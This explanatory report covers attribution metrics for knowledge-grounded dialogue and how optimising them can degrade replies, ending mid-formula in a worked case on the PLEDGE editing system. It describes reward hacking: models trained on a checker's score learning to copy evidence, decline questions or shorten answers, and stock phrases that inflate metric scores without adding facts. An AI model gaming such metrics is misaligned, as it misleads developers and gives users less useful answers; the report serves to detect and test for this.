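# How optimising an attribution metric can make dialogue responses worse, and how to detect it

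## What an attribution score measures in a dialogue

A knowledge-grounded dialogue system is a conversational program that bases its replies on a source text, such as an encyclopedia article, a product manual or a page of search results. People who build or buy such a system need to know how far the source supports its replies, a property researchers call attribution and many papers call faithfulness or groundedness. Human readers can judge attribution, but they are slow and expensive, so developers often use an attribution metric, which is an automatic score that estimates it. Some developers also use the score to improve the system, by editing responses to raise it, picking the highest-scoring of several candidates, or training a language model on it. This can raise scores while making responses less useful to the user, because they copy more of the source, contain less information, or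 no longer answer the question.

Attribution measures whether the source supports a response, not whether the response is true. A response that repeats an error in its source is therefore fully attributed, and a true statement is unattributed if nothing in the source supports it.

### The task and a standard dataset

In *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*, Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues (2024) describe a system that takes the conversation history *x* and evidence *e*, a span of text from a larger collection, and returns a response *y*. A good response has to fit the conversation and represent the evidence accurately. Chawla and colleagues assume that someone has already picked suitable evidence. Attribution metrics rest on the same assumption, because they measure how well the evidence provided supports the response, even when a better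 passage was available.

Much of the research on this task uses conversations between two people with unequal knowledge. In *Wizard of Wikipedia*, Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) had pairs of crowd workers chat in writing about 1,365 topics, including commuting, Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger. One worker played a curious apprentice, and the other played a wizard, who could read Wikipedia passages that the apprentice could not see. Before each of the wizard's turns, a search system fetched passages that matched the recent conversation. The wizard then clicked on one sentence to build a reply around, or chose "no sentence used". Wizards were told to work the passage into a relevant and engaging reply rather than parrot it. The dataset contains 22,311 dialogues with 201,999 turns.

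The dataset is useful for testing a metric because it records the sentence the wizard selected as evidence for each grounded reply. ParlAI's official documentation for *Wizard of Wikipedia* lists this sentence in the field "checked_sentence". The selected sentences average only 27 words, according to *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021), so a system can paste all of the evidence into a reply, which would be impractical with a ten-page document.

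### The human standard

Both Chawla and colleagues and Dziri and colleagues take their idea of attribution from the Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) framework, which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) set out in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. Under AIS, a statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary hearer would agree with the sentence "According to *P*, *s*".

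In a conversation, the rater must first work out what a reply means in context, because many replies are unclear on their own. In the main example of Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and learns that it was *Wonderwall Music*, released in November 1968. The user then asks how old he was at the time, and the system answers, "he was 25 years old". The rater uses the earlier turns to fill in who was 25 and when, and judges the fuller sentence "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released". Rashkin and colleagues call this restatement the explicature. A Wikipedia paragraph with Harrison's birth date and the album's release date supports it, even though the paragraph doesn't give his age when the album came out, because AIS allows paraphrase and simple inference.

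The full definition has four conditions:

- the system supplies a source along with its sentence;
- the sentence has a clear meaning in its context;
- its explicature is a statement that can stand alone, which rules out questions and commands;
- a hearer would affirm "According to *P*", followed by the explicature.

Raters first read the dialogue history and the response without the source, and decide whether they understand the response. They then see the source and decide whether it supports all the information in the response. Hiding the source at first stops them from using it to interpret a vague response.

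The word "all" makes the standard strict. One rater guideline concerns a reply that dates the opening of the New York subway to "late 1904", which fails because the source gives only 1904. In another case, a reply written by a person says that "You'll Never Walk Alone" comes from the 1945 musical *Carousel*. The year is correct, but the reply fails because the passage does not contain it. The rule follows from what AIS measures, which is whether a reader could use the source to confirm what the system wrote. It also means that raters don't have to know the truth about every subject. Dziri and colleagues apply the same rule, counting unverifiable information as unattributable whether or not it is true.

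AIS deliberately excludes whether the source is trustworthy and whether the response is relevant to the user's question. In one case, a user asks in what era the British Invasion in music took place. The system lists bands at the forefront of it, and raters pass the response because the source supports the list. A system can therefore get a perfect AIS result with replies that don't answer the question. Rashkin and colleagues intended AIS to be used alongside measures of other qualities.

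Human replies also score badly by this standard. Rashkin and colleagues rated 200 replies by human wizards, all to turns that contained a question, and only 16% passed. A model steered towards the evidence reached 92%. The wizards were meant to be engaging as well as informative, and they mixed in opinions and personal remarks. One told an apprentice from Kentucky that the wizard's own parents came from there. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that strict attribution can conflict with what people want from small talk. A model that outscores the human replies in this dataset has stayed closer to the evidence, but it may not converse better.

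### How the automatic substitutes work

The simplest metrics compare words. Overlap F1 counts the words that the response shares with the evidence, divides that count by the length of each, and takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions. BLEU and ROUGE, older scores from translation and summarisation, similarly compare sequences of words. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so synonyms can count as matches. Overlap F1 ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get a perfect score against each other.

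An entailment model, or natural language inference (NLI) model, addresses the relation between two texts more directly. It is trained on pairs of texts labelled by whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Attribution can then be scored as the probability the model assigns to the evidence entailing the response. Chawla and colleagues use RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, trained on a standard inference dataset, and take the logarithm of this probability as their attribution score. The metric Q² instead generates a question from the response, looks for an answer in the evidence, and compares that answer with the response.

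Checkers are a more specialised descendant of the entailment model. *MiniCheck* (2024) describes one that takes a document and a single sentence and returns a score between 0 and 1. Above 0.5 the sentence counts as supported. If there are several documents, the highest score decides. Contradicted sentences and sentences that the document leaves open both count as unsupported, which is closer to AIS than the three-way label is. For a longer response the usual summary is the share of sentences that pass. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, write this score as

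R(y) = (number of sentences *s* in *y* with g(*s*, *P*) ≥ κ) / (number of sentences in *y*),

where g is the checker's probability that the passages *P* support the sentence and κ is the threshold.

*MiniCheck* scores each sentence without the ones before it, so the checker lacks the context a human rater uses to work out the explicature. To address this, the developers had GPT-4 rewrite sentences so that they could stand alone. This changed between 11% and 57% of the sentences, depending on the dataset, but average accuracy stayed level or fell slightly. The developers suggest that models can often infer the missing context, though they still believe the step is necessary in general. Their test data came mostly from summaries and long answers. A conversational reply such as "25, I think" depends far more on the previous turn, so their result is weak evidence that a checker can do without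 context in dialogue.

A sentence is also a coarse unit. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that sentences in biographies by the ChatGPT of the time held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. Their method splits a response into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and checks every one against a knowledge source. *OpenFActScore* (2025) keeps the same two steps, which it names atomic fact generation and atomic fact validation. The score is a precision:

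score = supported claims / all claims.

If a response makes ten claims and the evidence supports eight, it scores 0.8. Deleting the two unsupported claims rightly raises the score to 1.0, but so does deleting everything except one supported claim. Min and colleagues warn that their measure ignores recall, so a model that makes fewer claims or often declines to answer may score higher. The measure also weights every claim equally, so a trivial detail counts as much as the answer to the question.

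Many current tools use a general-purpose language model, called a judge, to do the whole job from written instructions. In *Ragas* (2023), a toolkit for systems that answer from retrieved text, the judge first receives the question and answer and writes a list of statements. In a separate prompt, it receives the statements and the retrieved text, without the question, and identifies which statements the text supports. The judge therefore uses the question to spell out what a short answer means, but not to check whether the text supports it. To score relevance separately, the judge writes a question that the answer would fit, and the program compares it with the user's question. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists this relevance score alongside faithfulness, the familiar ratio of supported claims to all claims.

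A few metrics also take the user's question as input. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) describes ARES, whose judge classifies a query, a passage and an answer together. Its only labels are "faithful" and "unfaithful", so even with the question as input, it does not measure how well the answer serves the user.

| Kind of metric | What it takes in | Unit it scores | What it does not take in |
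|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap or similarity | Response and evidence | Whole response | History; for plain overlap, word order |
| Entailment model | Evidence and response | Usually the whole response | History |
| Checker | Evidence and one sentence | Sentence | History and neighbouring sentences |
| Claim-by-claim precision | Evidence and one claim | Claim | What the response left out |
| Prompted judge (Ragas) | Question, to split the answer; evidence, to check it | Statement | Question, during the check |
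| Trained judge (ARES) | Question, passage and answer | Whole answer | Earlier turns |

Metrics with the same name may also measure different things. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used the DeepEval software package, whose faithfulness score is high when no claim contradicts the evidence. Systems with retrieved evidence scored between 0.893 and 0.902, while the same set-up without evidence scored 0.978 because there was nothing to contradict. The answers given without evidence would have failed under AIS. Anyone judging a reported gain in "faithfulness" should therefore first check whether the metric accepts or rejects claims that the evidence doesn't address.

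No kind of attribution metric is the obvious choice. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compared eight automatic scorers with human labels and found none that stayed close to the best on every dataset. A prompted judge was more consistent across datasets, but it cost about a hundred times as much and its scores could change from run to run.

### Fit to the conversation, and whose words

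Chawla and colleagues use "specificity", a term from earlier work on Google's LaMDA dialogue model, to mean how well a response fits the conversation. A specific response follows from what the user and the system have just said, so if the user asks a question, the response at least acknowledges it. Specificity in this sense does not depend on how concrete or detailed the wording is. "The bridge is 2,737 metres long" is concrete, but it has almost no specificity as a reply to someone who asked who designed the bridge.

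Chawla and colleagues estimate specificity automatically as the log-probability that DialoGPT, a model trained on conversations, assigns to the response as the next turn. Unlike an attribution metric, this score depends on the conversation history and not on the evidence, so a fluent but fabricated response can score well.

Responses also differ in how much of the evidence's wording they reuse. An extractive response copies the wording, while an abstractive one restates the content in new words. Dziri and colleagues measure this by the average length of the copied spans. Pham and colleagues use the copy share, the fraction of a response's words that are in word-for-word matches with the evidence, counting only matches above a minimum length. They call a sentence copied if its copy share reaches a set threshold and authored otherwise.

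A sentence can pass the support test and still give the user nothing new. Pham and colleagues call a sentence vacuous if the checker accepts it when the user's question replaces the evidence. Their example is "The song was released", in answer to a question about a song.

Copying the evidence is the surest way to get a high attribution score. Chawla and colleagues point out that a system can maximise its entailment score by returning the evidence verbatim, and Pham and colleagues describe a copied sentence as supported "almost by construction". The high score is usually correct, since a faithful copy also passes AIS. Metrics err when they rank a copy above an equally well-supported paraphrase, a bias that Dziri and colleagues found across the metrics they tested.

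### An invented example

Suppose a user is thinking of buying an octopus and asks, "Would I have it for long?" The evidence is one sentence: "The common octopus typically lives for one to two years, and the female dies soon after her eggs hatch." The table gives three possible replies. The overlap scores are F1 values calculated from every word, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The entailment and specificity scores are made up for illustration, on a scale from 0 to 1.

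| Reply | Overlap F1 | Entailment | Specificity | Passes AIS? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The common octopus typically lives for one to two years, and the female dies soon after her eggs hatch." | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.40 | Yes |
| "Probably not: a common octopus usually lives only a year or two." | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.90 | Yes |
| "What a great idea! My cousin kept one for five years and adored it." | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.80 | No |

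Most people would want the paraphrase, because it answers the question and stays within the evidence. The entailment score helps here, since it puts the story about the cousin far below the other two responses. Word overlap hardly separates the paraphrase from the story, because each shares four words with the evidence.

Both attribution scores rank the copy first because it matches the source word for word, which leaves the entailment model no inference to get wrong. The paraphrase opens with "Probably not", which has no meaning without the user's question, and the model never receives that question. Neither score penalises the copy for including an unrequested detail about eggs or for leaving the user to work out the answer.

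A checker with a threshold of 0.5 would pass both the copy and the paraphrase, so the copy would have no advantage on this question. Over thousands of questions, though, a system that always copied would probably still have the higher average, because some sound paraphrases would score below the threshold and very few copies would.

### When the score becomes the target

Attribution scores are useful as long as the responses haven't been optimised to score well. Among ordinary responses, a low entailment probability often means the system made something up, and a developer who investigates the low scorers will find real faults. But if a developer generates fifty candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one, or rewards a model for high scores, the process favours any feature that raises the score, including copying from the source.

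This is an instance of Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces it to Charles Goodhart's observation about monetary policy, that statistical patterns tended to break down once policymakers tried to steer by them. Marilyn Strathern later generalised it into the familiar form: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a division of the law into four types by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and all of them have a counterpart here:

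- **Regressional:** every score contains some error, so picking the highest scores also picks responses that the checker overrated by chance.
- **Extremal:** a relation that holds for ordinary scores fails at the top of the scale, where the verbatim copies are.
- **Causal:** a change can raise the score without affecting what made good responses score well, as when an editor adds words from the source to a reply that was already sound.
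- **Adversarial:** someone with a different aim exploits the metric, such as a vendor who tunes a product to a published benchmark.

In this report, metric gaming means that a score rises without a matching rise in the quality it stands for. It doesn't require intent, so a team that wants better-supported answers can produce it, and so can an editing program that has no aims. When it happens in training, researchers call it reward hacking.

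Developers usually justify a metric by its correlation with human ratings on ordinary responses. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026), a paper on metrics that compare a response with a reference answer, argues that a metric must also withstand text written to raise its score. The same reasoning applies to attribution metrics. A high correlation on ordinary responses is a good reason to use a metric for monitoring, but a weak reason to use it as an optimisation target.

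## Testing a metric before making it a target

Optimisation can favour kinds of response that a system rarely produced at first. An evaluator can write such responses by hand and score them before any editing or training begins. Most of these tests need little computing and no human labels. The last one needs labels, so it makes sense to run it only on metrics that have passed the others.

### Responses that nobody would want

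The first response to score is the evidence itself. Chawla and colleagues set up a mock system called Attribution-Oracle, which returns the evidence word for word whatever the user has said. A second mock system, Specificity-Oracle, returns DialoGPT's own continuation of the conversation and never receives the evidence. They then scored every real system relative to these two. On the attribution scale, Attribution-Oracle scores 1 and Specificity-Oracle scores 0, and on the specificity scale the scores are reversed. An attribution score of 0.8 therefore means that a system is four-fifths of the way from ignoring the evidence to copying it, which is not necessarily an improvement.

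The same test should include good human replies. On these scales, human replies scored 0.19 for attribution and 0.30 for specificity, and their harmonic mean of 0.23 was lower than that of any real system in the comparison. The low attribution score is partly justified, because the human wizards freely added remarks of their own. The low specificity score is harder to justify, because people wrote these replies to the person they were talking to. Chawla and colleagues suspect that the metrics don't capture the richer and more varied sentences that people write. Whatever the cause, a system that raises both scores is moving away from how people in the dataset talked.

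Their other experiment, which needs no hand-written responses, used T5, a language model from 2019. They fine-tuned it on *Wizard of Wikipedia* and then deleted varying shares of the words in its input at test time. Deleting words from the conversation history raised attribution and lowered specificity, and deleting words from the evidence did the opposite. The model stayed the same throughout, so a developer could have reported a gain in attribution just by hiding part of the conversation from it. The experiment dates from early 2024, and a current model might react differently to a garbled history, for instance by asking what the user meant. But the test is easy to repeat on any system, and it gives a whole curve, whereas the two mock systems give only the end points.

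Claim-by-claim precision also rewards saying very little. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, measured how much this distorts comparisons between models by having six of them explain strategic decisions in Formula 1 races from timing data. In this setting, a program can list every fact that a good explanation should include, such as the laps on which a driver changed tyres, which makes it possible to measure recall, the share of those facts that the model stated correctly.

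In Portuguese, grok-4.3 had the highest precision of the six models, at 0.89, but it covered only 46% of the relevant facts and came last on the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest precision, at 0.82, but came first on the harmonic mean because it covered 84% of the facts. It made almost twelve claims per explanation, compared with about four for grok-4.3. GPT-5.5 was only 0.001 behind grok-4.3 in precision, so the exact order at the top means little, but the difference in coverage is large and precision does not measure it. When the prompt asked for every supportable fact, average recall in English fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two of the five models tested improved.

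Nobody has a complete list of the facts relevant to an open conversation, but an evaluator can write down the one or two facts that each test question calls for. The evaluator can then check whether the metric scores a near-empty reply that omits those facts above a fuller one.

A response can score well by being repetitive as well as by being brief. *Core* (2024) gives the example of a system that, when asked for a biography of Joe Biden, repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and gets a perfect score for factual precision. To prevent this, *Core* counts only informative claims that the response has not already made.

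A top score for the verbatim copy is not by itself a reason to discard a metric. These responses show the evaluator which shortcut scores highest, and so which behaviour optimisation is likely to produce. Pham and colleagues found that models trained on a checker's score learned to copy, decline questions or shorten their answers, depending on the model and the reward.

### Harmless additions and rewordings

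A sound metric's score should rise when someone corrects an error and stay the same when someone only changes the wording. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six metrics against this standard: QuestEval, which generates and answers questions; SummaC-Conv, which is built on an entailment model; three specialised models (UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck); and GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge. They call all the scored texts summaries, but some were generated answers or single claims. None of the datasets consisted of replies from a knowledge-grounded conversation.

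The test began with summaries that people had marked as inconsistent with the source, each paired with a minimally corrected version. A GPT-4 model then rewrote the faulty summaries in several ways without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing, simplifying or reordering them. Another edit added a sentence from the source that had little to do with the summary.

QuestEval showed no meaningful improvement when the errors were corrected. Adding the irrelevant source sentence raised the SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck scores, often by at least as much as a real correction did. This matters for optimisation because adding the sentence is a small-scale form of copying, which dilutes the error without removing it. Any score that averages over sentences has this weakness. A two-sentence response with one unsupported sentence scores 1/2, and pasting in one sentence from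 the source raises it to 2/3.

Rewording a summary with a negation that kept its meaning also often lowered its MiniCheck and UniEval scores. In one example, the original summary said that someone mistakenly believed a test was on a certain day, and the reworded version said that they did not realise it was not on the day they thought.

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested six metrics by applying seven such edits to summaries of science-fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. Scores on all six changed to some degree. They changed least for a newer, larger version of MiniCheck, though it still had trouble with equivalent negations, especially in the legal texts. AlignScore dropped sharply on paraphrased court summaries. GPT-4o wrote the edits and an entailment model checked them, so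 a few may have changed the meaning, but that is unlikely to explain why some metrics' scores changed so much more than others' on the same edits.

Ramprasad and Wallace then tested whether they could raise scores on purpose. They took the fragment "the document discusses" from word pairs that were unusually common in the highest-scoring summaries. They also wrote a sentence that just says the summary is supported, such as "The summary entails the information the document discusses." Neither contains any fact about the source. These phrases scored over 0.2 points higher than the original summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck when submitted in place of a summary. They raised a summary's score by 0.1 to 0.15 when added to the end of it, about as much as a real correction did.

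The two researchers picked the four cases in the table as illustrations, so the jumps are larger than average. The MiniCheck row uses the fragment, and the other rows use a version of the assertion.

| Metric | Subject of the summary | Summary alone | Phrase alone | Summary plus phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | People in critical condition | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| UniEval | A benefit of byte pair encoding | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
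| AlignScore | Release date of the PlayStation 4 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| MiniCheck | "Structural memory" in water | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

They found that adding the phrases often raised scores by more than the difference between summaries by small models such as Llama-7B and summaries by larger ones such as GPT-4. On a leaderboard that used one of these metrics, adding a stock sentence could therefore have raised a system's score more than switching to a better model.

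Failures on unusual inputs like these matter more once a metric becomes a target, because selection and training search for unusual inputs that score well. One could object that no summariser writes like this, and that a metric can't be expected to handle inputs unlike those it was built for. This objection has some force when the metric only monitors a system that nobody is tuning to it. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that people present these metrics as able to score any pair of document and summary, which leaves it unclear what would count as an unusual input.

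It is unclear how far the numbers apply to dialogue. Replies are shorter than most summaries, so an added sentence makes up more of the text, and conversation has its own stock phrases. An evaluator should therefore test the metric with phrases that a chatbot might learn to add, such as "According to the information provided" or "Here is what the source says".

### Prompted judges and contradicted beliefs

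The prompted judge, GPT-4o-mini, did best in these tests. It scored corrected summaries higher, its scores changed little when the wording changed, and the added phrases hardly affected them. Its weakness is that facts a judge learned in training can interfere when the source contradicts them.

To test this, Ramprasad and Wallace used ConflictBank, a dataset that pairs true claims from Wikipedia with false variants and supplies articles altered to make the false variants appear correct. An altered article supports the false claim and not the true one, but the judge still scored the true claim higher in about 3% of cases. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported claim higher in only 0.2% of cases. The average score gap between supported and unsupported claims was also smaller with altered articles.

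Other judges have done far worse than a 3% error rate on a related task. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen judges to mark answers against an answer key, then swapped the correct entry in the key for a wrong one. A judge that followed its instructions would mark by the new key. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 8 to 49 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the kind of swap, and much of the loss came from rejecting answers that matched the key. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points. Some larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family, so size alone did not explain the difference.

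Prompting helped only partly. On science questions with random swaps, a firmer instruction cut GPT-4o's loss from 49 points to 34, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66. The problem was worst for stable, well-known facts and slight for facts that change quickly. The experiment graded short answers against a key, so it doesn't give an error rate for attribution in dialogue. But it suggests that the test should include passages altered to contradict a well-known fact, such as the location of Mount Everest, each with one reply that follows the passage and one that is true but unsupported by it. The newest judges may well pass, but a judge chosen in 2024 and never replaced might not.

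### Supported paraphrases and unsupported near-copies

Adding and rewording sentences tests a metric one edit at a time. Testing it across real replies can show whether it tracks support or merely shared wording. The main evidence from dialogue is BEGIN, a benchmark that Dziri and colleagues built from 12,288 replies by four systems of the GPT-2 and T5 generation. The systems were trained on three conversation datasets, including *Wizard of Wikipedia*. Three annotators labelled each reply as fully attributable, not attributable or generic (such as "I don't know about that"). About 70% were not attributable, and under a quarter were fully attributable.

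Attributable replies had a higher median score than unattributable ones on every overlap and similarity metric. But when Dziri and colleagues divided the replies by how much wording they had copied, unattributable replies that copied heavily scored higher on average than attributable replies that used new words. This held for the word-overlap metrics, the similarity metrics and Q². Among the replies that used new words, only Q² still clearly separated the attributable ones from the unattributable ones. Entailment classifiers also tended to classify an unattributable reply as attributable if it shared many words with the evidence.

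One reply in the benchmark repeats names from its evidence but gets the facts wrong. The evidence mentioned the number of Pokémon episodes and, separately, that Ringo Starr and George Carlin had narrated *Thomas the Tank Engine*. The system told the user that Ringo Starr created Pokémon and George Carlin directed it. A metric based mainly on whether the same names appear in the reply and the evidence would still count several matches.

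Generic replies and long sources also made the metrics less reliable. Generic replies had lower median scores than unattributable ones on the overlap and similarity metrics, so a system tuned to those scores would do better by inventing something than by admitting ignorance. In the two collections other than *Wizard of Wikipedia*, where the evidence averages 215 and 271 words, supported replies scored nearly the same as unsupported ones.

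No classifier scored above 46% on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall across the three labels. These low scores come partly from how the researchers matched the labels. They treated "neutral", the entailment label for a claim that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, as "generic". Many invented claims are neutral in this sense, so a classifier could label one correctly by the entailment definition and still be marked wrong. The finding about copied wording is more reliable because it also appears in metrics that use no labels.

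Ramprasad and Wallace found a similar pattern in their test texts. They trained a small classifier to predict the human labels from surface features alone, such as shared word pairs and shared names, and called a text hard if the classifier was confidently wrong about it. All six metrics did worse on the hard texts. Some decline is inevitable, since any metric that correlates with word overlap must do worse where overlap predicts the wrong label. The size of the drop is more informative, and it was largest for the older metrics, QuestEval and SummaC-Conv.

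An evaluator can build a small version of this test from pairs of replies. For each piece of evidence, one reply restates it in new words, and the other keeps most of the wording but changes the meaning. Dziri and colleagues corrupted source sentences in several simple ways to make training data, including swapping subject and object, replacing names with others of the same type, and replacing verbs. The same methods can produce the near-copies for this test. The useful number is the share of pairs in which the metric scores the paraphrase higher. An average over all replies can hide failures on these pairs because it also includes easier cases.

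### The evaluator's own data

A metric can pass the earlier tests and still fail on the texts that matter to a particular team. The usual measure of how well it separates supported from unsupported responses is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen supported response scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, counting ties as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. Suppose three supported responses score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two unsupported ones score 0.6 and 0.3. The supported response scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

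AUROC uses only the ranking, so it allows comparisons between scorers with different scales but doesn't show whether a threshold of 0.5 is sensible. It also weights every pair equally, whereas a developer who keeps the best of fifty candidates depends on the top of the ranking. That developer should also read the highest-scoring responses.

The audit by Ding and colleagues shows how much the figure can vary between datasets. Four of their datasets seem to pose the same task, deciding whether the cited evidence supports a sentence from a generated answer. The table gives AUROC for three of the eight automatic scorers and for a prompted judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The judge's figures come from smaller samples, and about 15% of its attempts produced no usable score.

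| Dataset | Average evidence length | Entailment model | BERTScore | MiniCheck | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA | 103 words | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 82 words | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| ExpertQA | 174 words | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| LFQA | 321 words | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The entailment model was the best automatic scorer on AttributedQA but performed close to chance on LFQA. BERTScore, one of the weaker scorers on AttributedQA, was the best on LFQA. Long evidence is a likely cause of the entailment model's drop, but the audit does not establish this. Doubling the amount of text the model could read made no difference, and at similar evidence lengths it still did much better on one dataset than on another. It was again the best scorer on HAGRID, a separate collection with long answers but short quoted evidence. An entailment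 model with different training data reached 0.72 on LFQA, so the drop is specific to the first model rather than common to all entailment models.

Choosing the scorer with the best average on other datasets worked poorly. Ding and colleagues picked the best scorer on three of the datasets and applied it to the fourth, repeating this for each dataset in turn. On average, the chosen scorer fell 0.17 short of the best one available. MiniCheck, used on every dataset, fell only 0.04 short, so it is a reasonable starting point for a team with no labels yet.

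They also rescored the BEGIN replies, excluding the generic ones, and the results are more encouraging than the original study's. The entailment model and MiniCheck both reached about 0.89 overall, and plain word overlap reached 0.77. On the collection with the longest sources, the entailment model fell to 0.76 while MiniCheck stayed at 0.88. Long sources are therefore largely no longer a problem for the better checkers, at least on this benchmark. However, the new scores do not separate copied replies from reworded ones, so the bias towards copying may remain.

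Human labels are hard to replace here because two models that agree may share a mistake. When Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 each labelled 160 items, they agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement) but only moderately with people (about 0.47). The number of labels needed is manageable. With 100 supported and 100 unsupported responses and a true AUROC of 0.8, the standard formula gives a 95% margin of about ±0.06. This is enough to distinguish a working scorer from guesswork, but not to separate two good scorers.

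A metric also has to change when responses change in the way that matters. Ding and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small Qwen models with a reward for grounding. The reward depended on whether the evidence supported each sentence, and on whether that support disappeared when the evidence was removed. They then compared answers to 948 questions before and after training. In the smaller model, training changed 89.9% of the answers, most of them substantially. The share of expected short answers found in the text went from 0.299 to 0.297, ROUGE-L from 0.219 to 0.225, and the average number of citations from 1.05 to 1.04. The larger model's scores changed just as little.

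The experiment shows that these three scores can stay flat while nearly every answer changes. It can't show that they would miss a real improvement, because Ding and colleagues do not claim that grounding improved, and a single untuned training run may have achieved little. None of the three is an attribution metric, but developers often report similar scores as proof that nothing else was harmed. Flat scores of this kind are poor evidence that users will see the same quality as before.

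### A procedure

The steps run from cheap to expensive, and an evaluator who has several candidate metrics can drop the weak ones along the way.

1. Score a verbatim copy of the evidence, a fluent reply written without it, a reply with one safe fact, that fact repeated several times, "I don't know", and a good human reply. If the copy beats the good reply, limit the copy share and never optimise the metric alone. If the one-fact reply wins, add a check for the facts that the question calls for. If repetition wins, remove duplicate claims before scoring.
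2. Delete increasing shares of the conversation history and generate the replies again. If attribution rises, accept later gains only when a measure of fit to the conversation has held steady.
3. Correct some real errors and note how much the score rises. Then add stock phrases and irrelevant source sentences to the uncorrected replies. If these gain about as much as the corrections did, choose another metric as the target.
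4. Score pairs of supported paraphrases and unsupported near-copies. If the near-copies often win, the metric may still help to find suspicious replies for a person to read, but it should not select or train anything.
5. For a prompted judge, add passages that contradict well-known facts. If it prefers true but unsupported replies, try a newer judge or a checker, and have people review replies that rest on such sources.
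6. Have people label a sample of the system's own replies, and calculate AUROC separately for short and long evidence. If no metric does clearly better than guessing on some part of the data, leave that part out of the optimisation. If two metrics do well, optimise one and keep the other as a held-out metric, a score that plays no part in editing, selection or training.

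## Editing responses towards the score: a worked case

In early 2024, Chawla and colleagues built PLEDGE ("plan, edit, generate"), a dialogue system that edits its output to raise an attribution score and a specificity score together, and then asked people to rate the results. Editing raised the combined automatic score for all three versions, but the combined human rating did not rise for any of them. The experiment was small and used an old language model, but the published tables and examples are detailed enough to trace where most of the extra points came from.

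### Writing from a plan

Before each reply, PLEDGE produces a short plan describing what the reply should be like. An editing program changes the plan, and a language model then writes the reply from it. Chawla and colleagues edited plans because corrections to a finished reply often clash with the conversation. With an edited plan, the model can write a new reply that takes the conversation and the evidence into account.

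They tried three kinds of plan. A keyword plan lists the important words of the reply in order. A structural plan consists of eight labels, which cover:

- what the reply does, such as informing or asking, and the emotion it conveys (two labels);
- whether it is in a personal voice, with words such as "I", or an objective one;
- how rare its words are;
- whether an entailment model finds that it follows from the evidence;
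- how many of its words also occur in the evidence;
- how much wording it shares with the user's last turn and with the system's own last turn (two labels).

A full plan contains both the labels and the keywords.

A program computed the training plans from the human replies in *Wizard of Wikipedia*, and the T5 model learned to produce the plan first and then the reply. Its training loss was the sum of the error in predicting the plan and the error in predicting the reply given the plan. In early runs the model relied so heavily on the plan that it ignored the conversation and the evidence, so Chawla and colleagues randomly deleted and shuffled parts of the plans during training.

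Two of the training examples show that a reply can get worse labels even though most people would rather talk to the wizard who wrote it. In the first, a user says they are a huge fan of science fiction, and the wizard answers warmly that the way its storytellers handle social questions makes the stories relatable. This reply is labelled "not entailed" and "low" for words shared with the evidence. In the second, a user remarks that the Nordic places seem beautiful, and the wizard replies, "denmark is on the edge of sweden and norway and germany." That reply is labelled "entailed" and "high".

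### How the editor chooses a change

The editor is MASKER, which *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer with Padded Masked Language Models* (Malmi, Severyn and Rothe, 2020) introduced for tasks such as turning negative reviews into positive ones. MASKER needs one collection of texts in the unwanted style and another in the wanted style, but the texts don't have to be matched in pairs.

Chawla and colleagues used automatic scores to make the two collections. They scored the human replies in the training data for attribution and specificity, and combined the two scores. They used the plans behind the highest-scoring 30% of replies as the wanted style and those behind the lowest-scoring 30% as the unwanted style. No person judged whether these plans were good.

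The editor is a masked language model, which learns by filling in blanks. During training it receives plans with a few words or labels hidden, plus a marker for the collection each plan came from. It can then estimate how likely any piece of text would be in a high-scoring plan and in a low-scoring one. To make an edit, the program tries every possible position in the plan and calculates

edit score = [H(new) − H(old)] − max(0, L(new) − L(old)).

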